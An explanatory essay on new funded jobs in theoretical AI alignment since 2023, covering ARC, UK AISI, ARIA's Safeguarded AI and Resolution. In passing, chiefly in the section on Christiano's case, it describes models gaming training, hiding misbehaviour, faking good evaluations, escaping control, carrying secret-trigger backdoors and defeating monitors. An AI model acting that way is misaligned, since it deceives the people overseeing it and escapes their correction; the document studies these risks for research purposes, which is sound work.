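# New funded positions for formal and mathematical alignment research since 2023

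## What a theory job in alignment is, and how few there were in 2023

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems do what people intend. Engineers build a modern AI system by training a neural network on examples and rewards until it performs well, rather than by programming its behaviour line by line. Nobody can simply read off what the network has learned. Most alignment researchers run experiments on such networks. A smaller group does theoretical alignment research, which means looking for proofs, definitions or mathematical explanations that bear on whether AI systems do what people intend.

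In 2023 only a handful of employers paid for theoretical alignment work. Three more bodies have since funded posts for mathematicians, theoretical computer scientists and software verification specialists: the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder; the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI; and Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was hiring theorists before any of them. People in the field disagree about whether these jobs form a labour market, in which theorists can enter the field, move between employers and stay, or a few separate niches.

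### Proof and experiment

*AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, calls a system misaligned when it aims to do things people do not want it to do. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* covers both preventing a system from carrying out dangerous actions it attempts and designing systems that never attempt them.

Good behaviour in training is weak evidence of what a network has learned. Training data determine a network's behaviour only on the inputs they contain, and UK AISI's *Learning Theory* points out that infinitely many functions fit the same data but differ on other inputs. Suppose that people reward an AI assistant for answers they like. It may have learned to tell the truth or to please them, and as long as they like true answers, there is no way to tell which from its answers.

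An experimenter faced with this problem builds a situation where the true answer differs from the flattering one, runs the model in it, and counts how often it gives each. According to 80,000 Hours, a theorist usually aims to name a property that a safe learning algorithm should have, then find either an algorithm with that property or a way to check for it.

Debate shows how a theory job differs from an experimental one. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judges between them. It is a method of scalable oversight, the supervision of AI on tasks that people cannot check directly. An experimenter would stage debates on questions with known answers and measure how often the judge picks the right one. Theorists have tried to prove that honesty is the winning strategy. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that in one version, prover-estimator debate, the prover's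 claims are correct most of the time when both players have settled into their best strategies. The theorem requires, among other conditions, that the argument not depend on a single fragile step, and part of the proof relies on an exponential-time algorithm, which is far too slow for large problems. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists two related open problems for theorists: finding a better notion of fragility, and either proving that the exponential time is unavoidable or finding a counterexample.

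The argument for paying people to do alignment theory is that testing could miss some failures. Someone may have given a model a backdoor, an alteration that makes it misbehave only on a secret trigger, and the backdoor may be impossible to detect before the model meets that trigger. Passing more tests can't rule out a backdoor, but a theorem about when defence is possible might.

However, a theorem covers only the situation its author has modelled. A guarantee about debaters that use their best strategies doesn't help if training stops before they learn those strategies. A guarantee that a system is right in all but a small fraction ε of cases treats the failures as random, but UK AISI's alignment team worries in its research agenda that an advanced model could choose where they fall. The team therefore expects proofs to be one part of the argument that a system is safe, with experiments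 supplying other parts. Theory jobs likewise seem best understood as complementing experimental jobs, not replacing them.

### The kinds of mathematics

"Theorist" covers people who might struggle to read each other's papers.

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying what a system must do and proving that it does so. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a version for AI with three components. A world model describes the system's surroundings mathematically, a safety specification states what is acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof that the system meets the specification, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not. The approach depends most on the world model, which has to cover every future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification. If the model leaves one out, the system can be dangerous even when the proof contains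 no errors.

Much of this work goes into finding certificates. A certificate is a mathematical object that is easy to check and whose existence shows that a system meets its specification. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's programme thesis of May 2026, gives the Lyapunov function as the standard example. This is a function V of the system's state that behaves like energy in a machine with friction. V is zero at the state where the engineer wants the machine to rest, is positive at every other state nearby, and falls along every path the machine can take. If such a V exists, the machine returns to rest after a small disturbance. Finding V may take great ingenuity or a lot of computing, but checking a proposed V takes much less.

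Applied category theory uses an abstract mathematics of composition to describe how complex systems are built from parts. A power grid combines continuous physics, on-off switches, random demand and perhaps a neural network controller, and engineers model these in different languages. Ammann is betting that such languages are all diagrams in the same mathematical sense, so that a single framework can combine them.

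Computational complexity theory is the study of how much time and other resources it takes to solve a problem. It applies to alignment mainly through scalable oversight, because a human judging a stronger AI resembles a weak verifier questioning a powerful prover whose replies can't be trusted, a setup complexity theorists already knew well.

Learning theory concerns what a system trained on some data will do on other data. Its results are often asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training method becomes acceptably safe when quantities such as training time and data are large enough. How large they must be is a separate question, and real training runs may never reach that size. Some alignment groups use singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models such as neural networks learn. Researchers can measure one of its quantities, the local learning coefficient, during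 training in the hope of catching abrupt changes in what a model is learning.

Game theory studies agents who choose strategically, and economists have used it to produce many results that may or may not apply to alignment. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* discusses a 2015 result by Carroll, that an employer who does not know what options a worker has does best with a linear contract, under which pay rises in proportion to output. The proof assumes that the worker has no option, such as sabotage, that would severely harm the employer, and one would not want to assume this about an AI system.

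Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what goals, beliefs and decisions are for an idealised agent. It is the furthest of these subjects from existing systems, and its researchers were the first to lose their main employer.

### Theory hiring in 2023

That employer was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also in Berkeley. MIRI (2024) reports that it made agent foundations its focus in 2013, shifted its main effort to engineering-heavy research in 2017, and in 2023 put policy and public communication ahead of research because it thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress in time. MIRI parted with the agent foundations team at the end of June 2024. In August, Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured a grant.

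The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was the other obvious place to apply. It had two researchers when it advertised for one or two more in *ARC is hiring!*, for a round in early 2022. In June 2023, when it posted *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, its theory team had three permanent members, Paul Christiano, Mark Xu and Jacob Hilton, and up to three temporary ones. The pay was $150,000 to $400,000 a year for most people. The work was close to academic research in pure mathematics or theoretical computer science. Members spent most of their time alone on a problem, broke it into smaller ones, and checked in with an adviser perhaps twice a week. The team was still spending much of its time trying to turn informal questions about neural networks into precise mathematical ones. ARC paused hiring in January 2024.

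Beyond these two, openings were scattered. 80,000 Hours described ARC as one of the few organisations hiring contributors to theoretical research as of 2023. It also mentioned some work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and guessed that most contributor roles were in universities, for example as doctoral students. By contrast, it said a strong software engineer could apply for experimental roles straight away.

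*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists organisations with their founding dates and staff in full-time equivalents (FTE, one person's full working time), which allows a rough headcount. Five of those founded by 2023 are labelled "agent foundations" or "theoretical AI safety research": MIRI with 10 FTE, Dovetail Research with 5, ARC with 4, CORAL with 2 and Orthogonal with 1. The total of 22 is roughly 4 to 7 per cent of the technical field, which the same analysis puts at about 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025. The staff numbers are partly guesses from team pages and LinkedIn profiles, and they are mostly 2025 sizes applied to 2023 (ARC had three permanent theorists in 2023, not four). The count also misses theorists at universities and AI companies, but even twice as many would be a very small profession. The largest categories in the table are mostly experimental: miscellaneous technical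 research, the safety of language models, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network.

### Four things people call a position

The useful unit for counting jobs in this field is the funded position, meaning paid research time for a named person. Announcements use "positions", "roles" and "opportunities" interchangeably, though these are different things, so adding them up gives a meaningless total. Funded positions come in four forms.

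Most people take "position" to mean a salaried job. An organisation employs the theorist, usually with no end date, and can set the direction of the work. Such a job can still be insecure, as it was for MIRI's team when the leadership lost faith in the team's subject.

In a grant-funded post, the funder pays for a project, including the theorist's time, and a university is usually the legal employer. These grants typically have a fixed end. Under the April 2024 call for theorists in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA expected to pay for research time until September 2025. Grant-holders who wanted another year had to submit a new proposal, and outsiders could apply too. One grant may support a professor part-time and a junior researcher full-time, so counting grants does not give the number of people. The programme page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* also lists independent researchers with no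 university employer, whose income presumably ends with the grant.

Visiting appointments are short stays, often with a hiring decision at the end. In 2023, ARC's lasted one to three months. ARC used them to find out whether visitors suited a permanent job, and expected to make an offer to around half.

A fellowship pays a stipend for a fixed period, often to someone still learning the field, and the funder does not promise them a job afterwards. A ten-week mentored research programme and a doctoral stipend lasting several years can both be called fellowships, so the name alone is a poor guide to how long the funding lasts.

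A person can pass through all four in three years and appear in four different announcements.

### What would make it a labour market

Four tests distinguish a labour market from a set of niches. They are based on what a mathematician with a secure university post would want to know before giving it up, not on a textbook definition.

In a job market, several independent employers compete for the same people, so some theorists hold two offers at once and employers have to improve their terms to hire them. If one employer wants category theorists, another wants complexity theorists, and neither would interview the other's candidates, the jobs are a niche. The employers' independence matters as much as their number. Two institutes funded by one philanthropist are closer to one employer than to two, because the philanthropist can close both by changing their mind.

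It also matters whether positions outlast their first grant. Almost any funder can create twenty positions for eighteen months, so a programme should be judged by how many of those twenty people are still doing paid alignment theory a year after the money runs out, whether through renewal or with a different employer. If most have gone back to their old subject, the programme funded some research but didn't establish a profession.

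Newcomers also have to be able to get jobs, which takes more than an open invitation. ARC's hiring in 2023 was very open: it welcomed mathematicians who had never worked on alignment, and chose among applicants by a three-hour test of puzzles, a phone call and a day on site. But it had very few places, and it expected to skip the visiting stage only for people with an established research record. A niche can advertise widely and still hire people its staff already know, so the evidence to look for is who got the jobs and what they were doing before.

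The last test is whether other employers want the skills a theorist learns on the job, such as the debate theorems, the certificates, or one institute's way of reasoning about neural networks. General ability does not count, because any good mathematician can find work somewhere, in a university or a bank. In a market, another employer will pay extra for two years of this experience, whereas in a niche it will regard them as years spent on somebody else's framework, and the theorist will start again as a beginner.

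## Three views of what the new positions amount to

Alignment theorists have more places to apply in 2026 than in 2023, but it isn't obvious what the increase means. The people doing the hiring think the field neglected theory and has begun to correct the mistake. A more sceptical view is that a few funders have opened some small, specialised and mostly temporary niches. Both views may already be going out of date, because AI systems now do much of the proving that employers used to need mathematicians to do.

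### Demand for theorists has returned

Paul Christiano has made the most detailed case for hiring theorists. He founded ARC, went to work for the US government on evaluating AI models, and returned in August 2026 as ARC's executive director. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he explains why he chose to run a small theoretical institute over his other options, and urges readers to consider working there.

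His argument begins with current training methods, in which developers set up situations that penalise bad behaviour and train the model until it stops behaving badly. The model may have learned to do what people intend, or it may still be seeking reward by any available means and have learned to avoid getting caught. A sufficiently capable model of the second kind might escape human control as another way to cheat without a penalty, and it would have a strong incentive to keep its developers from noticing. A model with an ambitious long-term goal would be more dangerous but might look safer, because it would behave perfectly in every evaluation so that people would deploy it widely.

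Christiano argues that most current research tackles this problem in ways that could all fail. Some researchers adjust training in the hope that models will generalise well, but this won't help if very capable models learn to game any training developers devise. Others build monitors and controls to stop a takeover attempt, but even optimists about control expect it to fail once people can't recognise malicious behaviour when someone points it out. Researchers can also get better at detecting misalignment, but they would then have to correct it with the same methods, which may have stopped working. Christiano estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning better than people at nearly everything.

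Christiano thinks theory shouldn't wait, even though existing methods would buy time for people to find something better with AI help. He expects that time to be months or years, not decades, and thinks emergencies will take up much of the attention available. AI assistance may also be unreliable at this kind of conceptual work, producing research that looks good but isn't. He doubts that people will learn much by watching the old methods fail, because a model that tries to break into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to get reward needs only more capability to try something much worse. He thinks the best guess he wrote down in 2016 about what transformative AI would look like describes 2026 well, so he sees no reason why researchers can't do a lot of the thinking in advance.

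That is an argument for having a backup plan, and Christiano thinks ARC's is the most promising one. ARC wants to explain mechanistically why a network behaves as it does, and to use the explanation to predict what the network will do in new situations. For this to work, good explanations must exist, which he thinks is very likely, and finding them must not be much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less likely than not. He puts the chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent. Including some smaller benefits, he estimates that the next few years of ARC's work will cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent.

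These numbers are modest for a recruitment pitch. If the 10 per cent chance of success accounted for the whole reduction, success would on average remove about a fifth of the risk, so Christiano presumably thinks much of the danger lies beyond ARC's reach, or that somebody else might find the same answers without ARC. Still, cutting the chance of catastrophe by 0.4 percentage points would be worth far more than a few dozen salaries, and Christiano believes very few other options compare, which is why he says the safety community is "undervaluing this type of work". He doesn't give comparable figures for other projects, so readers have to take the comparison largely on trust.

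A commenter challenged the 20 to 30 per cent figure. Christiano had also written that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent, so the commenter asked how methods that fail on today's models could have a 70 to 80 per cent chance of lasting until AI is superhuman. Christiano answered that by "break down" he meant that developers can no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without having it take over. By that standard the methods haven't failed yet. He thinks existing systems won't take over, and that developers could push their methods much harder than they do.

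The definition cleared up most of the commenter's confusion but didn't settle the disagreement. The commenter thought most of what people call alignment research consists of building training environments vaguely associated with good behaviour, and that it has made little difference. Recent security incidents happened at roughly similar rates in all models, the commenter said, although companies had invested very different amounts in alignment. The commenter also thought the case that such work could align a superintelligence was very weak. Christiano said he did count such work among existing methods and gave it better odds than the commenter did.

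If the commenter is right and current methods are worse than Christiano thinks, the case for a theoretical backup gets stronger. Christiano's own answer weakens it. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle and that AI takes over anyway because developers implement them badly, and he calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. In that case, careful engineers would be more useful than theorists. He adds in a footnote that the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding, with "a bit of effort" for fundamentally new methods. So his argument supports hiring more theorists than the twenty or so employed in 2023, but not a general turn to theory.

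Another commenter doubted that mathematics could address the problem at all. Whether a system serves someone's intentions depends on the person, the circumstances and the consequences, and even a complete account of the system's internal computation would not contain those facts. Christiano touched on this difficulty when he answered a separate question in the thread about how ARC's method would preserve the intended meaning of a property. He wrote that ARC is working for now on phenomena whose meaning is precisely defined. He called the later step of referring to things that have no good definition the "philosophically tangled part" and said that his account of it was far from complete. If that step turns out to be the hard one, ARC may eventually need people with skills other than writing proofs.

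While Christiano argues for one research agenda, the founders of Resolution argue for a new kind of employer in their June 2026 launch announcement. They observe that alignment has had no large organisation focused on theory, although ARC and Simplex are growing. Small nonprofits have produced ideas, but none has yet changed how companies train their most powerful models, and doing so within two or three years would take more engineering than a small nonprofit can manage. The AI companies have the engineers, but in the founders' view their safety research has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all experimental.

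Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, was previously chief scientist of UK AISI and before that worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that the labs "just aren't doing any theory hardly at all". He attributed this to habit, since experiments have worked so well for so long in machine learning that people there find it hard to try anything else. He said the companies used to be rather dismissive of theory and now say they want it, but still aren't doing it. He worries that all their evidence comes from systems that people can more or less supervise. Nobody can experiment on a superintelligence before it exists, but a theorist can write a simplified mathematical model of one and ask whether a training method would work on it.

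Resolution also argues that partial success in one research area can fill a gap in another, so neither has to succeed completely. For example, a theorem about debate between AI systems that play their best strategies needs learning theory to show whether training can produce such debaters. Similarly, singular learning theory might show when in training an intervention would have the most effect, while scalable oversight might show what behaviour to aim for. The founders would also rather have everyone in the same building, because groups in different organisations that exchange ideas every six months will get very few exchanges if superintelligence is a few years off.

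Irving's own experience offers some support. While he was at OpenAI, he hired Beth Barnes, who ran debates between people about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. One winning strategy was to make a false argument so long and complicated that neither debater could find the flaw, so the honest debater could only say that there must be one. Irving says that this problem is easy to model theoretically and that nobody has a good solution to it, but it took an experiment on people to discover the problem. This is a better reason to have theorists work alongside experimenters than to hire many theorists.

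Irving also thinks theory is promising because so few people have tried it. People haven't yet treated alignment as a problem that deserves the best researchers from other fields, and he suspects that the right definitions may be fairly shallow. If so, a very good mathematician new to the subject could make progress in six months or a year. This is encouraging for anyone thinking of applying, but if the main results come within a year, the subject may not support a career.

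Some outsiders share the enthusiasm. In *Import AI 461* (2026), Jack Clark described the new organisation, then called Sequent, as a portfolio of under-resourced research bets, and welcomed that it would be independent enough to raise the alarm about AI companies. Clark co-founded one of those companies, Anthropic. His approval suggests that people in industry take this research seriously, but it doesn't show that companies are competing to hire the researchers.

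### A few separate niches

Hardly anyone seems to have argued publicly for the niche view, that the new theory jobs are dead ends, and Christiano and Irving have no sceptical counterparts. The view is an interpretation of the evidence, much of which comes from the employers themselves.

The first view is that the new positions amount to specialisation. Resolution's founders say a large organisation is necessary because several deep ideas are currently under development in "separated groups". This fairly describes a set of niches, and the founders present it as the problem they mean to solve. An earlier notice, *Public Call for Interest in Mathematical Alignment*, describes the people doing this work as scattered and mostly outside universities. The organisers came from MIRI, Timaeus (a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory to alignment) and several other small groups. They began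 by compiling a private list of who was interested, whereas an established profession would already have had conferences and job advertisements.

Many of the posts are also short. In 2026 Dovetail, an agent foundations group, used a grant from ARIA to offer a ten-week fellowship in graduate-level mathematics, which could be extended "funding permitting". It was open to people living in the UK, from enthusiastic undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers. Resolution may offer longer employment, but it doesn't currently plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentorship. It is therefore unclear where a beginner could work between a fellowship at Dovetail and a job at Resolution. Resolution's founders say that they may inadvertently reduce opportunities for younger researchers, and ask for ideas about creating posts like postdoctoral fellowships.

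Even a salaried job may depend on a research agenda that could soon fail. Christiano thinks ARC's agenda is stronger for being specific enough to fail, and that if it does fail, there is a significant probability ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. This is admirable as science, but it might make the job less attractive to a mathematician deciding whether to give up a permanent university post.

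The field has long depended on a few funders. In 2022 Vanessa Kosoy advertised for a researcher to join her on a mathematical theory of learning agents. The employer was a new charity in Israel, and the money came from a grant programme of the FTX Future Fund. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund, went bankrupt that November. The new employers are larger and their funders more reputable, but some of this dependence remains. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the organisation's only initial funder, and it will pay about a third of the grant only if hiring goes well and Resolution needs the computing power. Resolution hopes to add other funders later, and mentions the OpenAI Foundation and people made rich by an Anthropic stock market listing as possible sources. Money from those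 donors would reduce theorists' dependence on Coefficient Giving but tie their funding more closely to the fortunes of AI companies.

A newcomer reading a year of announcements about theory jobs could also keep seeing the same dozen names. Resolution's founding team came from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus. Irving and Christiano were colleagues at OpenAI in 2017. Christiano has since gone from ARC to government and back to ARC, and in September 2026 he joined the boards of OpenAI and its nonprofit, as Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He also sits on the committee that oversees safety across the company, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

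Some of this movement reduces the number of employers. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* (2026) reports that Resolution merged with Timaeus in its first couple of months and was approaching 30 staff. The founders may be right that pursuing their bets together is good for research, but a theorist who might once have applied to both organizations now has only one to apply to. Resolution plans to let the director of each research area hire independently, which would soften the effect, although all the directors report to Irving.

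Many mathematicians are looking for somewhere else to work. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026), an academic mathematician describes colleagues who fear losing their jobs to AI and senior researchers who are leaving for AI companies. Colleagues who once met warnings about AI with disbelief now ask what they should do, and the author has no good answer. Readers suggested ARC, ARIA's work on mathematical foundations, Kosoy's agenda and Resolution. Others doubted that a list of employers would help. One wrote that pointing people at the parts of the alignment problem that matter doesn't seem to work, because they tend not to stay with difficult foundational questions for years. Another said that many of the problems are ill-defined or too hard to make progress on, and a working mathematician agreed. If they are right, newcomers will need more than talent, and the jobs will tend to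 go to people who already know which questions are worth asking.

That is the most worrying argument for the niche view, and it contradicts Irving's hope that good theorists from other fields could contribute quickly. There is some evidence for Irving. Daniel Murfet, another of Resolution's founders, left a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won the Fields Medal, had left to work on safety at OpenAI. Neither case is much evidence of what would happen to an ordinary mathematician with a good doctorate and no reputation outside their subfield. Tsimerman's move also doesn't show that OpenAI has opened a theory department.

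The overlap between Resolution's interests and those of other groups also counts against the niche reading. Its launch announcement listed ARC's subject, the search for mechanistic explanations of what models know, among the areas that excited the founders, along with agent foundations, which MIRI dropped in 2024. Both would reassure a theorist worried about having only one possible employer. In the later interview, Irving still named agent foundations among the main initial areas, along with learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, the study of the personalities that models acquire, and philosophy, but he did not name ARC's subject. Resolution says its areas aren't fixed and invites people to propose others, so an ARC researcher could presumably still apply, but might not find a team already working on the same problems.

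### The work itself is changing

Employers of theorists may also be spending their money on different things than they did in 2023. Christiano writes that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work, and one of the posts he advertised in August was for an engineer to lead that automation. Irving describes Resolution as "pivoting more to the machines" after his team's earlier effort to bring more people into the field, partly because a computer can check a proof more easily than it can judge an experiment. If AI systems can expand conjectures, prove them or find counterexamples, the judgement to choose what to prove and the computing power to run the systems remain scarce. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and Irving names "definitional creativity" as one of the marks of a world-class theorist. An employer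 that believes this will pay a great deal for a few people with excellent judgement and spend much of the rest of its budget on computing. More money for theory might therefore create very few additional jobs for theorists.

### Where the views part

The simplest disagreement is about how many posts there will be and how long they will last. Resolution aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff by mid-2028. The theory organisations that existed by 2023 total about 22 staff, so Resolution could become two to four times as large as all of them combined, although many of its staff will be engineers and experimenters. If demand has returned, most of these jobs should outlast the first grant, and some of the money should come from funders who weren't paying for theory before. If the jobs are niches, they will last as long as one funder stays interested. If ARC's central bet fails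 by the summer of 2027, an earlier test will be whether its theorists find other theoretical work in alignment or go back to what they did before.

Entry and movement are harder to judge, because the same facts fit both readings. Resolution admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by trying to recruit the same people as everyone else. Employers would compete for staff in this way in a labour market, but also in a small circle where everybody already knows everybody. The backgrounds of the people hired after the founders would help distinguish the two, as would any moves between ARC's kind of mathematics and Resolution's. It's quite possible that a few dozen senior theorists have an active job market while everybody else faces closed niches. The fellowships certainly don't lack candidates. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many AI safety fellowships, most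 of them not in theory, accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants.

People who think demand has returned expect AI to make proofs easier to produce, which would make good theorists more productive and more worth hiring. But easier proofs could also let a small group do the work of a large one, and then the niches would shrink even as the research grew. How long this question stays open depends on when superintelligence arrives. Irving thinks it will most likely arrive within two or three years, though he hopes it takes ten or twenty. If it comes that soon, a two-year post would cover most of the time until then, and a theorist would have little reason to ask what comes after it. If it takes ten years or more, a mathematician who takes the same post at thirty will need another job before they are thirty-five.

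## ARIA's Safeguarded AI: what it paid mathematicians to do, and how its aims changed

Safeguarded AI is a £59m ARIA programme that began funding theorists in 2024. Its theory projects have 25 named leaders. That is slightly more than the estimated combined staff of the theory organisations that existed in 2023, although most of the 25 work at universities. ARIA has since cancelled one of the programme's three main parts, rebuilt another and changed the director. The programme is therefore a good test of what happens to theorists when their funder changes its plans.

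### The gatekeeper

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, is a software engineer who had spent years working out how mathematics could guarantee that AI is trustworthy. His plan began with a worry, set out in ARIA's call to theorists, that a capable AI system might solve the wrong problem very well, either because its operator meant something else or wanted something that society would not accept. ARIA proposed a "gatekeeper", which it described as an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA hoped to give AI the kind of numerical safety guarantee that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

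For an AI system that balances an electricity grid, people working with AI assistants would write the world model and agree on a specification, such as a limit on the probability of a blackout. Another AI system would search for the proof, and a small, trusted program would check it. Nobody knows the exact probabilities in a real grid, so ARIA wanted the limit to hold for every model in a class of plausible ones.

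It is very hard to prove anything useful about a large neural network. ARIA thought the most promising approach was to leave the advanced AI in charge and train a simpler backup controller beside it. The proof would then cover the backup, showing that from any state the advanced system could reach within a short period, the backup could take over and keep the grid safe.

In the most ambitious version of the plan, people would combine models of every process that matters for protecting humanity from catastrophe. A worldwide network of safeguarding AI systems would use the combined model to keep every AI, including one another, within the agreed level of risk. ARIA said that successful demonstrations were also meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers.

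ARIA divided the work into three technical areas. "Scaffolding" covered the mathematical languages for models and proofs, the software to store and check them, and an interface for people. "Machine learning" covered training AI systems to write the models and find the proofs. "Applications" covered trying the method in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA started with the mathematical languages, which it labelled TA1.1, because most of the programme depended on progress there.

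### What ARIA asked theorists for

ARIA offered theorists up to £3.5m in total, including VAT, for the first year. It expected to make 10 to 16 awards, which would average roughly £220,000 to £350,000 each, and set no upper limit on a single award. ARIA now lists 22 theory projects, so if they were all funded from the original budget, the average was nearer £160,000. Applicants could use the money to pay for postdoctoral researchers as well as their own time.

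Individuals, universities, companies and charities could apply. ARIA mainly wanted to fund people in the UK, and applicants abroad had to explain how their work would benefit the programme in the UK. It was open to arrangements that universities rarely offer, such as putting an early-career researcher in charge of a project or paying for more than 80 per cent of a senior academic's time. It also invited people who make mathematics videos and tutorials to help explain the more obscure ideas to engineers.

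Applicants didn't have to know all the mathematics in the call. ARIA thought that the people who model systems mathematically had split into groups that didn't know each other's abstractions, and it saw this as part of the problem to solve. But applicants did have to state in advance the theorems they hoped would be the main results of their papers, compare possible approaches, and explain how the project differed from what they would have done without ARIA's money. The last requirement was sensible because academics can easily redescribe their existing research to suit a new funder.

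Together, the projects were supposed to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages in which people, and later AI systems, could write world models, specifications, controllers and certificates. ARIA took as its example Edgar Codd's 1970 paper on relational databases, the theory behind most of the database software that followed. One grant-holder would be the lead author. The rest would meet every quarter to make their work fit together, and twice a year they would rate each other's collaboration in a confidential survey. ARIA said it was trying to approximate each project's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of what a member adds to a team, averaged over every order in which the team could have assembled.

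The languages had to let a world model combine three kinds of uncertainty: ordinary probability, as with a die; nondeterminism, where several things could happen and nobody can say how likely each one is; and partiality, where a process may never produce an answer. They also had to represent a neural network with 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box, and a small change to one component should require only a small change to the proof.

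To make the language this expressive, ARIA was willing to give up decidability, the guarantee that an algorithm can settle every question posed in the language. It also accepted that an AI system might fail to find a proof of something true. But people could rely on any proof the AI did find without trusting the AI, because a conventional program would check every step.

### The 22 projects

Most of the projects on ARIA's list resemble the research done in a university's theoretical computer science group. The largest cluster, about nine projects, uses category theory. David Jaz Myers, at the applied category theory institute Topos Research UK, works on double categories. These have two kinds of arrow, so a theorist can use one kind to connect systems and the other to compare them, for example to show that a simple model is a fair approximation of a complicated one. Matteo Capucci, an independent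 researcher, works on a related theory of specification languages, and David Corfield, also independent, works on the philosophy of applied category theory.

In April 2026 Capucci and Myers published a paper on building Lyapunov functions for a whole system out of its parts. They use assume-guarantee reasoning, which means showing that each component behaves well if its neighbours do, then combining the results. If this works at scale, engineers could certify a power grid one piece at a time. ARIA made its grant-holders meet in the hope that they would produce this kind of joint work.

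About seven projects concern programs and interacting processes. Ohad Kammar at the University of Edinburgh led the project on the "core representation" for the whole programme. Nobuko Yoshida at Oxford worked on specifying how autonomous processes communicate. Alex Kavvos at Bristol is studying event structures as a form of world model. Event structures record which events must come before others and which cannot both happen.

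The work of four more researchers is closer to checking particular systems. Alessandro Abate at Oxford works on certifying AI agents, Radu Calinescu at York on a general framework for verifying random systems, and Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham on certificates for systems that involve chance. Stefano Gogioso, at the company Hashberg, worked on faster calculations for verifying neural networks.

The remaining two projects are harder to group. Fernando Rosas at Sussex is looking for world models that describe a system at several scales. Vanessa Kosoy, who was already recruiting for alignment theory in 2022, had a project on learning-theoretic AI safety through a charity called ALTER. Her work is much closer than the other projects to what alignment researchers usually mean by theory. Safeguarded AI mostly paid people in established subjects to apply those subjects to AI safety, and 16 of the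 22 projects have leaders at universities.

### A certificate worked through

Giacobbe's project is about supermartingale certificates, and a small one needs only school algebra.

Suppose a machine has a backlog of x faults. At each step the backlog falls by one with probability 2/3 and rises by one with probability 1/3. These two probabilities are the world model. If the backlog reaches 0, the machine is safe and the process stops. If it reaches 10, the machine breaks down. The machine starts with one fault, and the specification allows at most a 1 in 500 chance that it ever breaks down.

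The certificate is the function V(x) = 2^x. After one step from x, its expected value is

(2/3) × 2^(x−1) + (1/3) × 2^(x+1) = 2^x × (1/3 + 2/3) = 2^x.

So V goes up in some runs and down in others, but on average it doesn't change. It starts at V(1) = 2, so the average over all possible runs is still 2 after any number of steps, provided that each run stops when it reaches 0 or 10. V is never negative, and it equals 2^10 = 1,024 in every run that has reached 10. If p is the probability of reaching 10, then 1,024 × p can't be more than the average, which is 2. Therefore p is at most 2/1,024, or 1 in 512, and the machine meets its specification.

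The exact probability is 1 in 1,023. The certificate's bound is about twice as high because it leaves out runs that end at 0, where V is still 1. Every run eventually ends at 0 or 10, so counting both kinds gives 1,024p + (1 − p) = 2, and p = 1/1,023. Using 2^x − 1 as the certificate would give this exact answer, but the looser bound is enough when the limit is 1 in 500.

That one line of algebra covers every state from 1 to 9 and runs of any length. Testing is much less convincing. If the risk of a breakdown were 1 in 1,000, a tester who simulated the machine 1,000 times would have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no breakdowns, and could not tell from that result whether the risk was 1 in 1,000 or zero.

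The same certificate works even when the exact step probabilities are unknown. If the backlog rises with probability u, the expected value of V after one step is 2^x × (1/2 + 3u/2), which is no more than 2^x whenever u is at most 1/3. V is then a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected value never increases, and the 1 in 512 limit holds for every machine with u up to 1/3. This is a small example of the guarantee ARIA wanted, which covers a whole class of world models.

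But if u is really 0.4, the chance of a breakdown is about 1 in 113, more than four times the limit in the specification. The checker would still accept the proof, because the proof is about the written model.

Real controllers have too many states for anyone to guess a function like 2^x. ARIA's approach is to train a neural network to act as V, then check it with a trusted program. Giacobbe's project extends the method to temporal logic, a language for statements about time, such as "after every fault, the machine eventually returns to a safe state". For each kind of statement, a theorist has to work out which inequalities V must satisfy and prove that those inequalities guarantee the statement. An AI system can then search for a V that satisfies them.

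### How the plan changed

The machine-learning area was supposed to supply that AI. ARIA planned to give a single £18m grant to one new or existing non-profit, and set a deadline of 1 October 2025. By its own account, ARIA had already funded up to five teams for three and a half months to develop full proposals, but it then cancelled the whole area.

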